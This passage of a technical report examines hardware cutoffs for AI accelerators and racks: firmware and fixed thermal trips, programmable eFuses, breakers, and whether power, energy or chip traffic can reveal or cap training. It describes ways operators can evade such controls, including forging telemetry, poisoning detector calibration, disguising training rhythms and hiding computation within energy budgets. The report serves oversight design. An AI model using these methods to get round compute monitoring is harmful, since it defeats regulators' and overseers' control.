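The next step, at cluster level, explicitly depends on software. NVIDIA's *Runbook* describes a monitoring program that compares each GPU's remaining thermal margin with the slowdown threshold for its model. The margin is the number of degrees left before the GPU reaches a reference temperature, so the H100's threshold of −2 is two degrees above that temperature. If the margin drops below the threshold, the program marks the server as faulty and other software keeps new jobs off it.

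The monitoring program checks a GPU only if a feature flag is enabled and a threshold is stored for that GPU. Otherwise it skips the GPU and raises no alarm. NVIDIA presents this as a way to avoid false positives, which makes sense for maintenance but would be the wrong way for a safety function to fail. The GPU's own slowdown doesn't rely on the monitoring program, so an audit should list the program's check and the slowdown as separate cutoffs, even though they use the same temperature.

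A user's summary in the forum thread *Nvidia-smi GPU T.Limit/ GPU Shutdown T.Limit Temp* describes a shutdown threshold above the slowdown threshold. It is unclear whether an owner can change these thresholds. NVIDIA's management library includes a function for setting temperature thresholds, but in *nvmlDeviceSetTemperatureThreshold API Returns INVALID_ARGUMENT Error* another user reports that it rejected an attempt to change the slowdown value. One rejected call is weak evidence that owners can't change the thresholds, and it doesn't show that NVIDIA's own firmware couldn't.

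### At the server's power input

Technicians replace a failed server while the rest of the rack keeps running. The new server's uncharged capacitors would draw a large surge of current from the rack's shared supply, so a hot-swap controller at its input makes the current rise gradually. Analog Devices' *Protection and Telemetry in AI with 800 V Hot Swap* describes this controller as the first component in the server's power path.

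The controller does this by adjusting the voltage on the gate of a MOSFET, a transistor that can carry a large current and regulate how much flows. It then keeps monitoring the current and turns the transistor off if a fault lasts longer than a programmable time limit. An electronic fuse combines the transistor, current sensor and control circuitry in a single chip, and has no element that melts.

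Texas Instruments' *TPS1689x 9V to 80V, 3.5mΩ, 20A Stackable Integrated Hotswap (eFuse)* is the data sheet for one intended for servers and accelerator cards, and it shows how a threshold can be half hardware and half software. The chip sends a tiny current, proportional to the load current, through a resistor on the board. It trips when the voltage across that resistor reaches a reference voltage. The tripping current is therefore

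I = V / (G × R)

where V is the reference voltage, R is the resistance and G is the ratio of the tiny current to the load current, about 18.2 millionths. With a resistor of 2,550 ohms and the default reference of 1 volt, the chip trips at about 21.6 amperes.

The board's designer solders the resistor in place, but other devices can change the reference voltage over PMBus, a wiring standard for managing power components. The voltage can be set from 0.3 to about 1.18 volts, so with the same resistor, a program could put the trip anywhere between roughly 6.5 and 25.5 amperes. It could also lengthen the timer that determines how long an overload may last.

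A designer can disable all writing over PMBus by connecting the chip's write-protect pin to ground. If the pin is left floating, a software command controls write access. An auditor should trace the pin on the actual board, because wiring it to a management controller instead of ground would also let the controller's firmware control write access.

Software cannot change some limits in either case. Texas Instruments lists a fixed fast trip at 73 amperes for short circuits and an absolute thermal shutdown at 150 °C. Both protect the electronic fuse and its wiring, but they are much too high to limit what a server computes, since the fuse is rated for only 20 amperes of continuous current.

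Unlike a circuit breaker, a transistor also stops current without separating two contacts. Power transistors often fail by short-circuiting, and a shorted one keeps conducting even when its control circuit signals it to turn off. The same chip includes a monitor that detects this fault but can't open the shorted transistor, so a second device upstream has to be able to cut the power.

### Breakers for 800-volt halls

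Huntington and Tu expect solid-state breakers to replace moulded-case ones in the long run on the 800-volt branches that feed the racks. Electronic sensing would then take the place of the thermal-magnetic breaker's passive trip.

The main reason is speed, because a solid-state breaker can clear a fault in less than a millisecond, while a moulded-case breaker can take up to about 20 milliseconds. Engineers measure the heating effect of a fault as the square of the current multiplied by the time. At the same current, clearing the fault in half a millisecond instead of 20 would reduce the heating effect by a factor of 40. The real advantage is larger because a fast breaker acts while the fault current is still rising.

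Slow clearing can also disturb healthy equipment, because a short circuit lowers the voltage on everything that shares the supply. Huntington and Tu say the slower breakers require either a second feed or extra stored energy to power equipment through the voltage drop. A fully loaded 125-ampere branch delivers 100 kilowatts, so supplying it for 20 milliseconds takes 2,000 joules.

Besides making arcs harder to put out, these DC systems can make faults harder for passive trips to detect. Their power converters can limit the current they feed into a fault, which also makes the fault less violent. If a converter held the short-circuit current to twice a breaker's rating, a magnetic element set at ten times the rating would never trip, and the bimetal modelled earlier would take 54 seconds from cold. An electronic sensor can treat the same current as a fault immediately.

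Supply, certification, availability and cost still prevent wide use of solid-state breakers. NVIDIA is concentrating on a 125-ampere air-cooled version and a 1,250-ampere version that will probably need liquid cooling. The paper does not specify whether fixed circuitry or firmware controls when the breaker trips. Both are possible, so a "solid-state" label does not answer the second audit question.

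The designs that use moulded-case breakers also put electronics in the hall. They include protective relays and shunt trips, which can open a breaker on an electrical signal, and contactors (heavy-duty switches under electrical control) that energise a rack's cable only after its connector has locked. These add more ways to disconnect a rack, and a failed relay can't prevent a thermal trip as long as the breaker keeps its bimetal.

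### Why engineers are choosing programmable devices

Passive protection inside the server is rarely discussed today. In Electronic Design's *Electronic Fuses* (2025), Robert Taylor of Texas Instruments compares electronic fuses with older hot-swap circuits built from separate electronic parts and doesn't mention bimetals. A bimetal could hardly replace either one, because it can interrupt a current but can't hold a surge at a safe level while capacitors charge.

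Taylor sells electronic fuses, but his reasons for using them can be checked. AI chips draw sudden bursts of current that can trip a breaker needlessly, and a programmable timer lets legitimate bursts through. An electronic fuse is also a single chip, which takes less room on a crowded board than a separate sensor, amplifier, comparator and transistor. Each 20-ampere fuse handles about a kilowatt, so a large server needs several in parallel. If they don't share the load evenly, the most heavily loaded one may shut everything down, so the fuses adjust their resistance to keep the shares equal.

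Operators also want data on what happened before a failure. A bimetal breaker leaves no record beyond the position of its handle, but a device that already measures current can log those events. Analog Devices suggests using the log to spot a power supply that is about to fail.

The shift to programmable devices has gone furthest inside the server and is only partly complete in the data hall. Product launches and design plans are better evidence of the direction of this shift than of how much equipment has already changed. Fixed limits remain at the extremes, such as 97 °C on Graphcore's chip or 73 amperes in the electronic fuse, while adjustable limits provide everyday protection below them. A specifier who wants a software-free cutoff at an ordinary operating level will therefore rarely find one in the catalogue, and will usually have to lock an adjustable device or add a separate one.

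| Cutoff | What senses | What decides | What acts | Who can change the threshold | Who can reset it | Trusted software needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphcore C600, 78 to 92 °C | On-chip sensor | Firmware | Firmware limits or removes power, or slows the clock | Presumably anyone able to replace the firmware | Automatic recovery after the two lower steps; not documented after 92 °C | Yes |
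| Graphcore C600, 97 °C | On-chip sensor | Direct hardware control | Forced reset | Not documented | Not documented | Apparently not, if the threshold is fixed |
| Intel processor thermal trip | On-chip sensor | Fixed detector | Processor halts | Set at the factory | Anyone able to reset the processor | No |
| Open Compute Project THERMTRIP# | Sensors on the module | Module logic of unspecified type | Module and baseboard cut the power | Not specified | Anyone able to power-cycle the module | Depends on both boards |
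| NVIDIA DRIVE OS thermal shutdown | Internal and external sensors | Hardware path, off by default | Power-management chip | Anyone able to install a new configuration can disable it | Not documented | Yes, to leave it enabled |
| NVIDIA GPU hardware slowdown | Temperature, power or an outside signal | Not fully documented | Core clock falls by half or more | Not documented | Not documented | Unclear |
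| Texas Instruments electronic fuse, overcurrent | Current sensor in the chip | Comparison with an adjustable reference | Transistor turns off | Board designer; also software unless write protection is wired on | Depends on the board | Yes, unless write protection is wired on |
| Moulded-case breaker, thermal-magnetic | Bimetal and electromagnet | Trip bar and latch | Spring parts the contacts | A person at the breaker, on adjustable models | A person at the breaker, unless it has a motor drive | No |
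| Solid-state breaker | Electronic current sensor | Fixed circuit or firmware, depending on the model | Semiconductors turn off | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

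## Choosing the physical quantity that triggers the cutoff

A thermal breaker works because it senses heat from the current, which is nearly the same as the harm it prevents, an overheated cable. A cable buried under loft insulation can still overheat at a current the breaker allows, because the breaker itself stays cool. But in ordinary wiring, nobody can overload a cable for long without also heating the breaker's strip.

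Whoever specifies the cutoff can judge a proposed trigger by whether the harm could happen while the quantity stays below its limit, and whether ordinary work pushes it above that limit. The candidates for AI hardware are temperature, current, accumulated energy and the traffic between chips.

### Temperature

A bimetal disc or a thermal fuse (a link that melts at a set temperature) pressed against an accelerator's metal cooling plate could release a latch without electronics. It would respond to temperatures that could damage the chip, as the catastrophic temperature trips on existing chips do with electronic sensors.

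Temperature is a poor guide to how much a chip is computing, because it also depends on how quickly the chip loses heat. *Cooling Matters* (2025) compares two servers with eight H100s each. Under load, the liquid-cooled accelerators ran at 41 to 50 °C and the air-cooled ones at 54 to 72 °C. Yet the liquid-cooled accelerators each performed 54 trillion operations per second, compared with 46 trillion for the air-cooled ones. A cutoff set at 52 °C would therefore have shut down the slower server and left the faster one running.

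Good cooling would keep a job below such a temperature limit, as with the C600's reset at 97 °C. A clogged filter or a failed fan could also trip the cutoff during an ordinary job.

### Current

At a constant supply voltage, current is proportional to power, so a thermal-magnetic breaker on a rack's feed already limits power passively. Current indicates when cables are overheating or supplies are overloaded. On the feed to a whole site, it also roughly indicates how much hardware is running.

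A cutoff triggered by power draw can't distinguish training from inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as holding thousands of accelerators at or near their rated power for days to months, and puts the power needs of training and inference at comparable levels. Such a cutoff also can't distinguish permitted training from forbidden training.

There is some difference between training and inference at their peaks. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, cite a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3 per cent of the available power unused, while inference left about 21 per cent. A threshold between 79 and 97 per cent might seem to separate them, but three things count against it:

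- The upper figure is 1.23 times the lower. IEC 60898-1 lets a household breaker's minimum tripping current fall anywhere between 1.13 and 1.45 times its rating, which is a wider range than the gap.
- Training's high peaks are brief, and a bimetal responds to heating over minutes.
- The same cloud study proposed using the spare power to run about 30 per cent more inference capacity, which would bring ordinary serving up towards the level of training.

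Vercellino and colleagues also cite a server with eight H100s that peaked at 8.4 kilowatts in training, 18 per cent below its rating, so training would not have triggered a cutoff set at 90 per cent of that rating.

### Recognising training by its power pattern

Proposals for monitoring AI hardware often cite an accuracy of 95 per cent. Ansari gives this as the accuracy of identifying AI training from readings such as power and accelerator use when nobody disguises a job. The original experiment was narrower, because every job was training a neural network and the challenge was to identify which kind. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released labelled records of 3,430 such jobs from a cluster of V100s, an older NVIDIA accelerator.

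Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, scored above 95 per cent on that task using seven readings, including power, temperature and memory use. Their data included no inference or weather simulations, so the result doesn't show how often a detector would mistake either for training. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) repeats the figure but warns that it may not hold for frontier AI in production.

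Researchers have since begun to measure the false-alarm rates that Ansari found missing in April 2026. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, taking nine readings, including power, at one-second intervals. Their classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate, with a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent. It did worse against disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of it, and detection fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when such a disguise was new to it. The readings also come through the GPU's management interface, so an operator who controls that interface could forge them.

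An external probe avoids the forgery problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the supply cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. They distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy. The most recognisable part of training was the optimiser update, when the program changes the model's numbers and power dips because the chip is mostly waiting for its memory. Disguising the training reduced its speed by 28 to 69 per cent. The disguise that was hardest to detect cut detection to between 48 and 88 per cent, but adding a rule that looked for the dip raised it back to at least 98 per cent.

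*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that needed no examples of training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 running a small model, and fitted the detector only to the work the operator had declared. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training. It also falsely flagged 0.6 per cent of windows while the model was generating text and 0.1 per cent while the GPU was idle. The detector is vulnerable during calibration. When 18 windows of training were mixed in with the 340 used to set the threshold, it missed one disguised run completely and raised no extra alarms to warn the inspector.

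An inspector may be able to measure only a whole building's power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates that case. In large training runs, all the accelerators compute together and then exchange results, so the building's power rises and falls about once a second. The paper's program tracks this rhythm as it drifts, and detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A cutoff that opened on every alarm would shut down a site that was doing no training about three times a day. Some permitted inference, such as processing a large batch of documents, can also have such a rhythm.

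These results suggest that training is fairly detectable, at least on one chip or in simulation, but a bimetal couldn't detect it this way because it responds to the overall level of current, not the pattern over time that distinguishes training. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson deliberately used features that ignore the level, and their probe doesn't register steady current. Rahman and Tajdari dropped level readings from the stage that separates training from inference, partly because a cheat could imitate them.

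A bimetal strip also smooths out the pattern. In the facility simulations, a meter that averaged over one second cut detection to about a third. The breaker modelled earlier has a time constant of 120 seconds, so if power drops by 30 per cent once a second, the strip's temperature rise varies by only about 0.1 per cent.

A different passive device, such as a tuned reed or pendulum driven by an electromagnet, could respond to rhythm, because it swings widely when the current varies at its natural frequency. But this would be a fixed-frequency test, and Kimpson and colleagues also simulated such tests. The better of these detected 98 per cent of training with a steady rhythm, but only 59 per cent when the rhythm drifted by a typical 0.1 hertz and 23 per cent when it drifted by 0.4 hertz. An operator could hide 88 per cent of windows from fixed-frequency tests by varying the amount of work in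 each step, without slowing the hardware.

So recognising training takes a program. That program could send a command to a separate cutoff, as Ma and Forzani envisage for their throttle, but the cutoff would then depend on software.

### Accumulated energy

Concern about training often focuses on its total computation. Ansari cites the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual additions or multiplications). No threshold on instantaneous power corresponds to that total, because a small cluster can reach it by running for longer. But every operation uses energy, so a device that added up energy use might be able to limit total computation.

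The conversion is

E = N × P / (u × F)

where E is the energy, N is the number of operations, P is the chip's power, F is its peak rate of operations and u is the utilisation, the fraction of that peak it achieves in practice. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 700 watts and 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, each operation takes 700 / (0.4 × 989 × 10¹²), or about 1.8 × 10⁻¹² joules. For 10²⁵ operations, that comes to 1.8 × 10¹³ joules, or 4.9 gigawatt-hours.

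Ten thousand H100s would use that much in 29 days, and a hundred thousand would use it in about three. The figure changes with the chip and with numerical precision (the number of bits used for each number). The table applies the same formula to NVIDIA's published ratings, assuming 40 per cent utilisation at full rated power.

| Accelerator | Precision | Rated power | Peak operations per second | Energy for 10²⁵ operations |
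|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16-bit | 400 W | 312 trillion | 8.9 GWh |
| H100 | 16-bit | 700 W | 989 trillion | 4.9 GWh |
| H100 | 8-bit | 700 W | 1,979 trillion | 2.5 GWh |
| B200 | 16-bit | 1,000 W | 2,250 trillion | 3.1 GWh |
| B200 | 8-bit | 1,000 W | 4,500 trillion | 1.5 GWh |

A budget written for A100s would therefore allow nearly six times as much computation on B200s at 8-bit precision. The budget also depends on where the meter is placed, because these figures cover only the chips, and a server also powers processors, memory and fans. A server with eight H100s was measured drawing 8.4 kilowatts, and at that rate the 4.9 gigawatt-hours would become about 7.4 at the server's input.

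The energy per operation varies even on one type of chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on A100s running large multiplications almost continuously. At 16-bit precision it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because multiplying some numbers flips more transistors than multiplying others. At those rates, 10²⁵ operations would use between 3.1 and 6.1 gigawatt-hours. Across all the precisions they tried, the range was 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, or 2.2 to 54 gigawatt-hours for 10²⁵ operations.

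The lowest-energy operations in that range multiplied zeros, which does no useful work. When the same researchers ran part of a real language model on real text, mostly at 8-bit precision, each operation added 2.5 to 3.2 picojoules to the chip's idle energy use. The range for useful work is therefore probably much narrower than 25-fold, although nobody has established a firm lower limit.

An operator can use whatever range is left to hide work. For example, the operator declares a certain amount of 16-bit work, and the inspector allows enough energy to run it on numbers that take a lot of energy to process. The operator instead runs it on numbers that take less, and uses the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. Kimpson and colleagues built schedules like this on an A100. The total energy matched that of a run with no hidden work, yet the hidden work reached 41 per cent of what the chip could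 have done at 16-bit precision in the same time. Their calculated worst case is 116 per cent, which is possible because 8-bit operations can run twice as fast. An inspector who could also rerun the declared work, observe the chip's clock and rule out some kinds of hidden work might bring the worst case down to 5.9 per cent, but they say that no method of observing the clock is ready to deploy.

An energy budget can still guarantee a ceiling on the number of operations if it assumes that each one uses the least energy possible. For A100s, that budget is 2.2 gigawatt-hours, but a legitimate 16-bit job whose numbers take more energy to process would use it up after 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the permitted total.

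Idle time and permitted work also use up the budget. An idle A100 drew at least 63 watts in those tests, so a year of idling uses as much energy as eight weeks at full power. If 10,000 H100s shared the 4.9 gigawatt-hours equally, each would have 491 kilowatt-hours, and a month of serving customers at full power would exhaust it. Someone would then have to decide whether to renew the budget, so the cutoff would again depend on an outside authority.

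Counting operations would match the rule better than counting energy. Ansari notes that the H100 already has performance counters that track floating-point operations, but software can reach them through firmware, and they were designed for debugging, not to resist tampering.

### Passive components that keep a running total

A bimetal loses its record of past heating as it cools, so an energy budget needs a component that changes permanently, such as an electrochemical cell with two silver electrodes in a suitable solution. When a steady current passes through the cell, silver dissolves from one electrode and collects on the other. By Faraday's law, 1.118 milligrams move for each coulomb of charge (one ampere flowing for one second). Thomas Edison's company billed its early customers in much the same way, by diverting a small fraction of their current through a jar containing zinc plates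 and weighing the plates each month.

An H100 with a budget of 491 kilowatt-hours, supplied at 48 volts, would draw a total charge of about 37 million coulombs. If all of that charge passed through the cell, it would dissolve 41 kilograms of silver. If a pair of resistors sent only one millionth of the current through the cell, the cell would need 41 milligrams of silver, roughly a centimetre of wire 0.7 millimetres thick.

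The cell also has to open the circuit. In some commercial timing cells, the voltage rises sharply when the silver runs out, but at a few millionths of an ampere this provides far too little power to separate a set of contacts. Adding an amplifier and a relay would make the device a hard-wired cutoff instead of a passive one. A mechanical release could keep it passive: the dissolving wire would hold back a spring, as the latch does in a breaker, until the wire became too thin and snapped. Some oceanographic instruments release their anchors in a similar way, using a current to dissolve a wire in seawater.

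Such a cutoff looks physically possible, but a working design would need much more than this calculation. Wire dissolves unevenly and may snap early. The solution can leak or dry out, and its resistance changes with temperature, which would change the fraction of current passing through the cell. The cell also measures charge, not energy, so a supply that rose from 48 to 54 volts would deliver 12.5 per cent more energy for the same reading. Anyone able to reverse the current could plate the silver back onto the wire and restore the budget.

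An ordinary fuse is less suitable because it can last for years below its melting current. Repeated surges wear fuses out, but too unpredictably for the wear to serve as a meter.

Another possibility is electromigration, in which a high current gradually pushes metal atoms along a very thin conductor until it breaks. The damage is permanent, but its rate typically grows with about the square of the current. At a fixed voltage, running at double the current for half the time would use the same energy but do twice the damage. The rate also depends steeply on temperature. With a typical activation energy of 0.8 electronvolts (a measure of that dependence), a link at 45 °C would last between five and six times as long as one at 65 °C, so better cooling would again allow more computation before the link breaks.

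### Traffic between chips

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* identifies fast communication between accelerators as a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems. Traffic between accelerators is therefore a more direct sign of a large training run than heat is. It is also informative. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 per cent of training disguised across several GPUs, and they attribute this partly to the way the chips communicate.

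It is hard to find a physical quantity on a fast data link that a passive sensor can respond to. Many of these links transmit continuously, filling the gaps between data with idle patterns to keep both ends synchronised. They also scramble the data so that ones and zeros stay roughly balanced. The average voltage on a cable, or the average light in a fibre, can therefore be almost the same whether the link is carrying traffic from a training run or only idle patterns. Telling the two apart requires electronics that can recognise the data.

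Even a perfect traffic meter would have trouble with ordinary work, because some of it also involves constant data exchange between accelerators. A large model may need several accelerators to serve a single request, and scientific simulations can spread across many as well. The workshop report proposes encrypted links that would limit how many accelerators can connect to one another, which would restrict cluster size without interpreting the traffic. But encryption requires logic and secret keys, so this wouldn't be a passive cutoff.

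### Where a passive trigger does fit

A passive trigger makes the most sense when the harm itself is too much power or heat. For example, software might raise clock speeds or disable power caps until accelerators draw more current than their cables can carry. The same breaker works whether the cause is a bug, an intruder or a model, because the only harm to prevent is the overheated cable.

A trip based on current can also enforce a fixed electrical allowance. Suppose a regulator permits a site to run 2 megawatts of accelerators, and the operator secretly installs more on the same feed. Running them all at full power would overload the breaker. The harm here is the unauthorised expansion, so current is a reasonable measure of it if the site has no other supply. The operator could still run extra machines at reduced power, and would gain some efficiency from doing so.

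Such an allowance also slows training. On the figures above, 2 megawatts of H100s at 16-bit precision would need about 102 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. B200s at 8-bit precision would need about 32 days, so a regulator would have to lower the allowance as chips improved. The allowance would also restrict permitted work, and whoever sets the threshold has to take that into account.

Deliberate overheating is the threat that a thermal trip matches most closely. An attacker who controlled a server's firmware could stop the fans, close a coolant valve and disable the firmware's own temperature limits to damage the hardware. A bimetal fixed to the chip's cooling plate would still bend. The attacker gains nothing by staying just below the bimetal's threshold, as long as that threshold is below the temperature that does damage. The bimetal has to be on the part at risk, because a power circuit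 or memory chip elsewhere on the board can overheat while the processor stays cool.

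## Setting the threshold and the delay

NVIDIA plans 125-ampere, 800-volt feeds for accelerator racks, each carrying 100 kilowatts at its full rating. In this example, the cutoff for one feed is a thermal-magnetic breaker at the supply end of the cable. The breaker must be rated for at least 800 volts DC to put out the arc that forms when its contacts open.

### Choosing the rating

In Huntington and Tu's design, a shelf in the compute rack converts the 800 volts to 54 volts with six 15-kilowatt supplies. Ignoring losses, the shelf can draw at most 90 kilowatts, or 112.5 amperes. If its normal load is 80 kilowatts, it draws 100 amperes. American wiring rules generally limit a load that runs for hours to 80 per cent of an ordinary breaker's rating, so this load needs a 125-ampere breaker.

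I calculated the trip times below with the earlier heat-balance model, using the same time constant of 120 seconds and minimum tripping current of 1.2 times the rating. For this breaker, that minimum is 150 amperes, which corresponds to 120 kilowatts. A GE Multilin relay manual gives equivalent formulas, and a standard for thermal relays (IEC, 2013) covers the thermal model behind them.

| Feed current | Power | Opens from cold | Opens after running at 100 A |
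|---|---|---|---|
| 125 A | 100 kW | Never | Never |
| 149 A | 119 kW | Never | Never |
| 160 A | 128 kW | 253 s | 194 s |
| 187.5 A | 150 kW | 123 s | 82 s |
| 250 A | 200 kW | 54 s | 33 s |
| 625 A | 500 kW | 7 s | 4 s |

A magnetic element set at ten times the rating, or 1,250 amperes, handles short circuits.

This breaker protects the cable well but does not limit computing, because a healthy shelf cannot draw 150 amperes whatever it is computing. The breaker would open if the shelf or cable failed, or if someone connected a lot of extra equipment.

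*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a working Meta cluster of about 83,000 GB200 accelerators. It reports that a panel feeding racks may tolerate a 10 per cent overload for 17 minutes, but opens in 60 seconds at 40 per cent. Starting from full load, the model gives 74 seconds at 40 per cent, which is close. At 10 per cent it predicts that the breaker never opens, which is wrong for that panel. A final design therefore needs the manufacturer's trip curve.

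### Peaks too short to matter

Thermal design power (TDP) is the sustained power that an accelerator's cooling and power supply are designed to handle. Accelerators briefly exceed it, and the Open Compute Project gives example peaks that a baseboard might have to supply. The table applies these peaks to the whole rack, assuming that everything in the rack peaks at once from the normal 100 amperes and that no capacitor reduces the peak.

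| Power, as a multiple of TDP | Longest duration | Feed current | Added heating, as a share of the rise needed to trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 20 µs | 200 A | 0.2 millionths |
| 1.6 | 2 ms | 160 A | 12 millionths |
| 1.5 | 5 ms | 150 A | 23 millionths |
| 1.2 | 10 ms | 120 A | 16 millionths |
| 1.1 | 20 ms | 110 A | 16 millionths |

For such short times the added share is (r² − p²)t/τ, where t is the duration, τ is the time constant, and r and p are the peak current and the normal load, each divided by 150 amperes. For the first peak, this is (1.78 − 0.44) × 0.00002/120, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷. A current of 200 amperes would have to last 65 seconds to open the breaker, more than three million times the 20 microseconds allowed in the example. Peaks in rapid succession would have to fill 42 per cent of the time to open it.

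A hard-wired cutoff with a fast electronic sensor needs a more carefully chosen threshold and delay. If it opened after one millisecond at 1.4 times TDP, it would trip on two of the five peaks in the table.

As the earlier example of repeated overloads showed, the bimetal's slowness also lets deliberate bursts through.

### How much computation a power ceiling removes

A load of 149 amperes, 49 per cent above normal, could run for years without opening the breaker. To limit computing, the specifier has to set the threshold below what the rack would otherwise draw. For example, the aim might be a ceiling of 60 kilowatts for a rack that normally draws 80.

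A breaker can't slow a rack down, so to avoid a trip the operator would use the accelerators' own power limits, which are software settings. The job would then continue more slowly. Several groups have measured how much these limits reduce speed.

In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) made 131 training runs on H200 accelerators with power limits from 200 to 700 watts. In every job, speed fell by a smaller percentage than power did. They divided the percentage fall in power by the percentage fall in speed and averaged the result over the limits they tried. The median ratio was 1.27 for dense models, which use their whole network for every word, and 2.10 for fine-tuning (further training) of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network at a time. The H200 saves power by slowing its arithmetic while its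 memory stays at full speed, so jobs that mostly wait for memory lose less speed.

These ratios cover only the accelerators' power. At Meta, accelerators typically use more than 70 per cent of a rack's power. If they use 70 per cent of the 80 kilowatts and the rest of the rack's draw stays the same, a ceiling of 60 kilowatts cuts their power by 36 per cent. Dense training would then lose roughly 28 per cent of its speed, close to the 25 per cent cut in the rack's total power, and mixture-of-experts fine-tuning would lose about 17 per cent.

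Small power cuts can slow training only slightly. In Ardestani and colleagues' simulations of large-scale training, a GB200 limited to 1,000 watts instead of 1,200 kept 95 per cent of its speed.

Serving a finished model often loses even less speed under a power limit, because accelerators that are writing output spend much of their time waiting for memory. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, tested small models on an H200. With short outputs or a single request, speed changed by less than 3 per cent between limits of 280 and 700 watts, but long outputs in large batches lost up to 44 per cent at 280 watts. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) reports no loss on an H100 writing output at 400 watts. On newer Blackwell accelerators, *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that a single request ran at the same speed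 at every limit from 400 to 600 watts, but 3.1 times slower at 300.

| Work | Accelerator and limit | Speed kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale training, simulated | GB200, 1,000 of 1,200 W | 95% | Ardestani and colleagues |
| Large-scale training, simulated | GB200, 900 of 1,200 W | 88% | Ardestani and colleagues |
| Writing output, one request or short outputs | H200, 280 of 700 W | Over 97% | Ma and colleagues |
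| Writing long outputs in large batches | H200, 280 of 700 W | As little as 56% | Ma and colleagues |
| One reasoning request | Blackwell, 400 W instead of 600 W | About 100% | *Where Does the Energy Go?* |
| One reasoning request | Blackwell, 300 W instead of 600 W | About 32% | *Where Does the Energy Go?* |

Operators may already run below a power ceiling that looks strict. Meta runs its GB200s at 1,020 watts, 85 per cent of TDP, because lower power per accelerator lets it fit more of them into the same building. In its simulations, a site with a fixed power supply got 9 per cent more total computation from accelerators at 1,000 watts than from fewer at 1,200. A ceiling at 85 per cent of TDP would therefore not reduce Meta's computation. New hardware also weakens a power ceiling, as it does an energy budget, by doing more computation per watt. The GB200 delivers about twice the H100's performance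 per watt.

A limit on a whole rack is also looser than one on each accelerator. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* points out that a shared budget lets a busy accelerator use power that an idle neighbour doesn't need. A breaker on the rack's feed allows this too.

### Manufacturing tolerance and warm air

According to Weinmann, manufacturers can choose the exact trip point within the limits a standard allows. UL 489 requires a 125-ampere breaker to open within two hours at 1.35 times its rating. If the breaker can carry its rating indefinitely, its minimum tripping current could be anywhere from 125 to 169 amperes, which corresponds to 100 to 135 kilowatts.

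That range is acceptable for a properly sized cable, but under a computing ceiling it can leave a large share of the permitted power unusable. A breaker guaranteed to open at a steady 60 kilowatts needs a rating of about 55 amperes. Some breakers with that rating might open at just over 44 kilowatts, so a careful operator with a limit of 60 would have to stay below 44. Testing each breaker and keeping only those near the desired threshold would narrow the gap, as would a hard-wired cutoff. The Open Compute Project recommends that modules report power to within 2 per cent, and a fixed circuit with that accuracy could enforce the same limit while leaving more than 57 kilowatts usable.

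Air temperature also changes the threshold. The same specification calls for modules to work in incoming air of 10 to 48 °C. Suppose the breaker sits in that air, its strip releases the latch at 130 °C, and the minimum current that trips it is 150 amperes at 40 °C. That minimum is then 143 amperes at 48 °C and 173 amperes at 10 °C. An operator could raise the power ceiling from 120 to 139 kilowatts by cooling the air around the breaker from 40 to 10 °C.

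Warm air alone is unlikely to cause nuisance trips in the original 125-ampere design, because a 100-ampere load would not trip the breaker until the surroundings reached 90 °C. A breaker set close to the normal load has much less margin. The compensating bimetal described earlier would remove most of the drift in both directions.

### Power swings in training

The rhythm that makes training detectable involves large swings in power. *EasyRider* (2026) describes an H100's power dropping by 80 per cent within milliseconds whenever the accelerators pause to exchange results. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) notes that the same jump appears at every level from the rack to the substation because the accelerators stay in step. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the American utility Dominion recorded a power swing at about 0.4 hertz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds,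 and at first mistook it for a grid stability problem. Faster fluctuations of 5 to 30 hertz can occur within the busy part of each cycle, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

The bimetal is too slow to follow any of these swings, but they still heat it more than a steady load with the same average current would. Heating depends on the square of the current, so the peaks add more heat than the pauses take away. A rack that spends half its time at 112.5 amperes and half at 22.5 averages 67.5 amperes, or 54 kilowatts, but heats the bimetal as much as a steady 81 amperes would.

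The 125-ampere breaker would stay closed. A breaker that enforced the 60-kilowatt ceiling exactly, with a minimum tripping current of 75 amperes, would open in about four minutes from cold, even though the rack's average power was 6 kilowatts below the limit. Anyone choosing a threshold for a training rack should therefore use the root-mean-square current (the square root of the average squared current) rather than average power.

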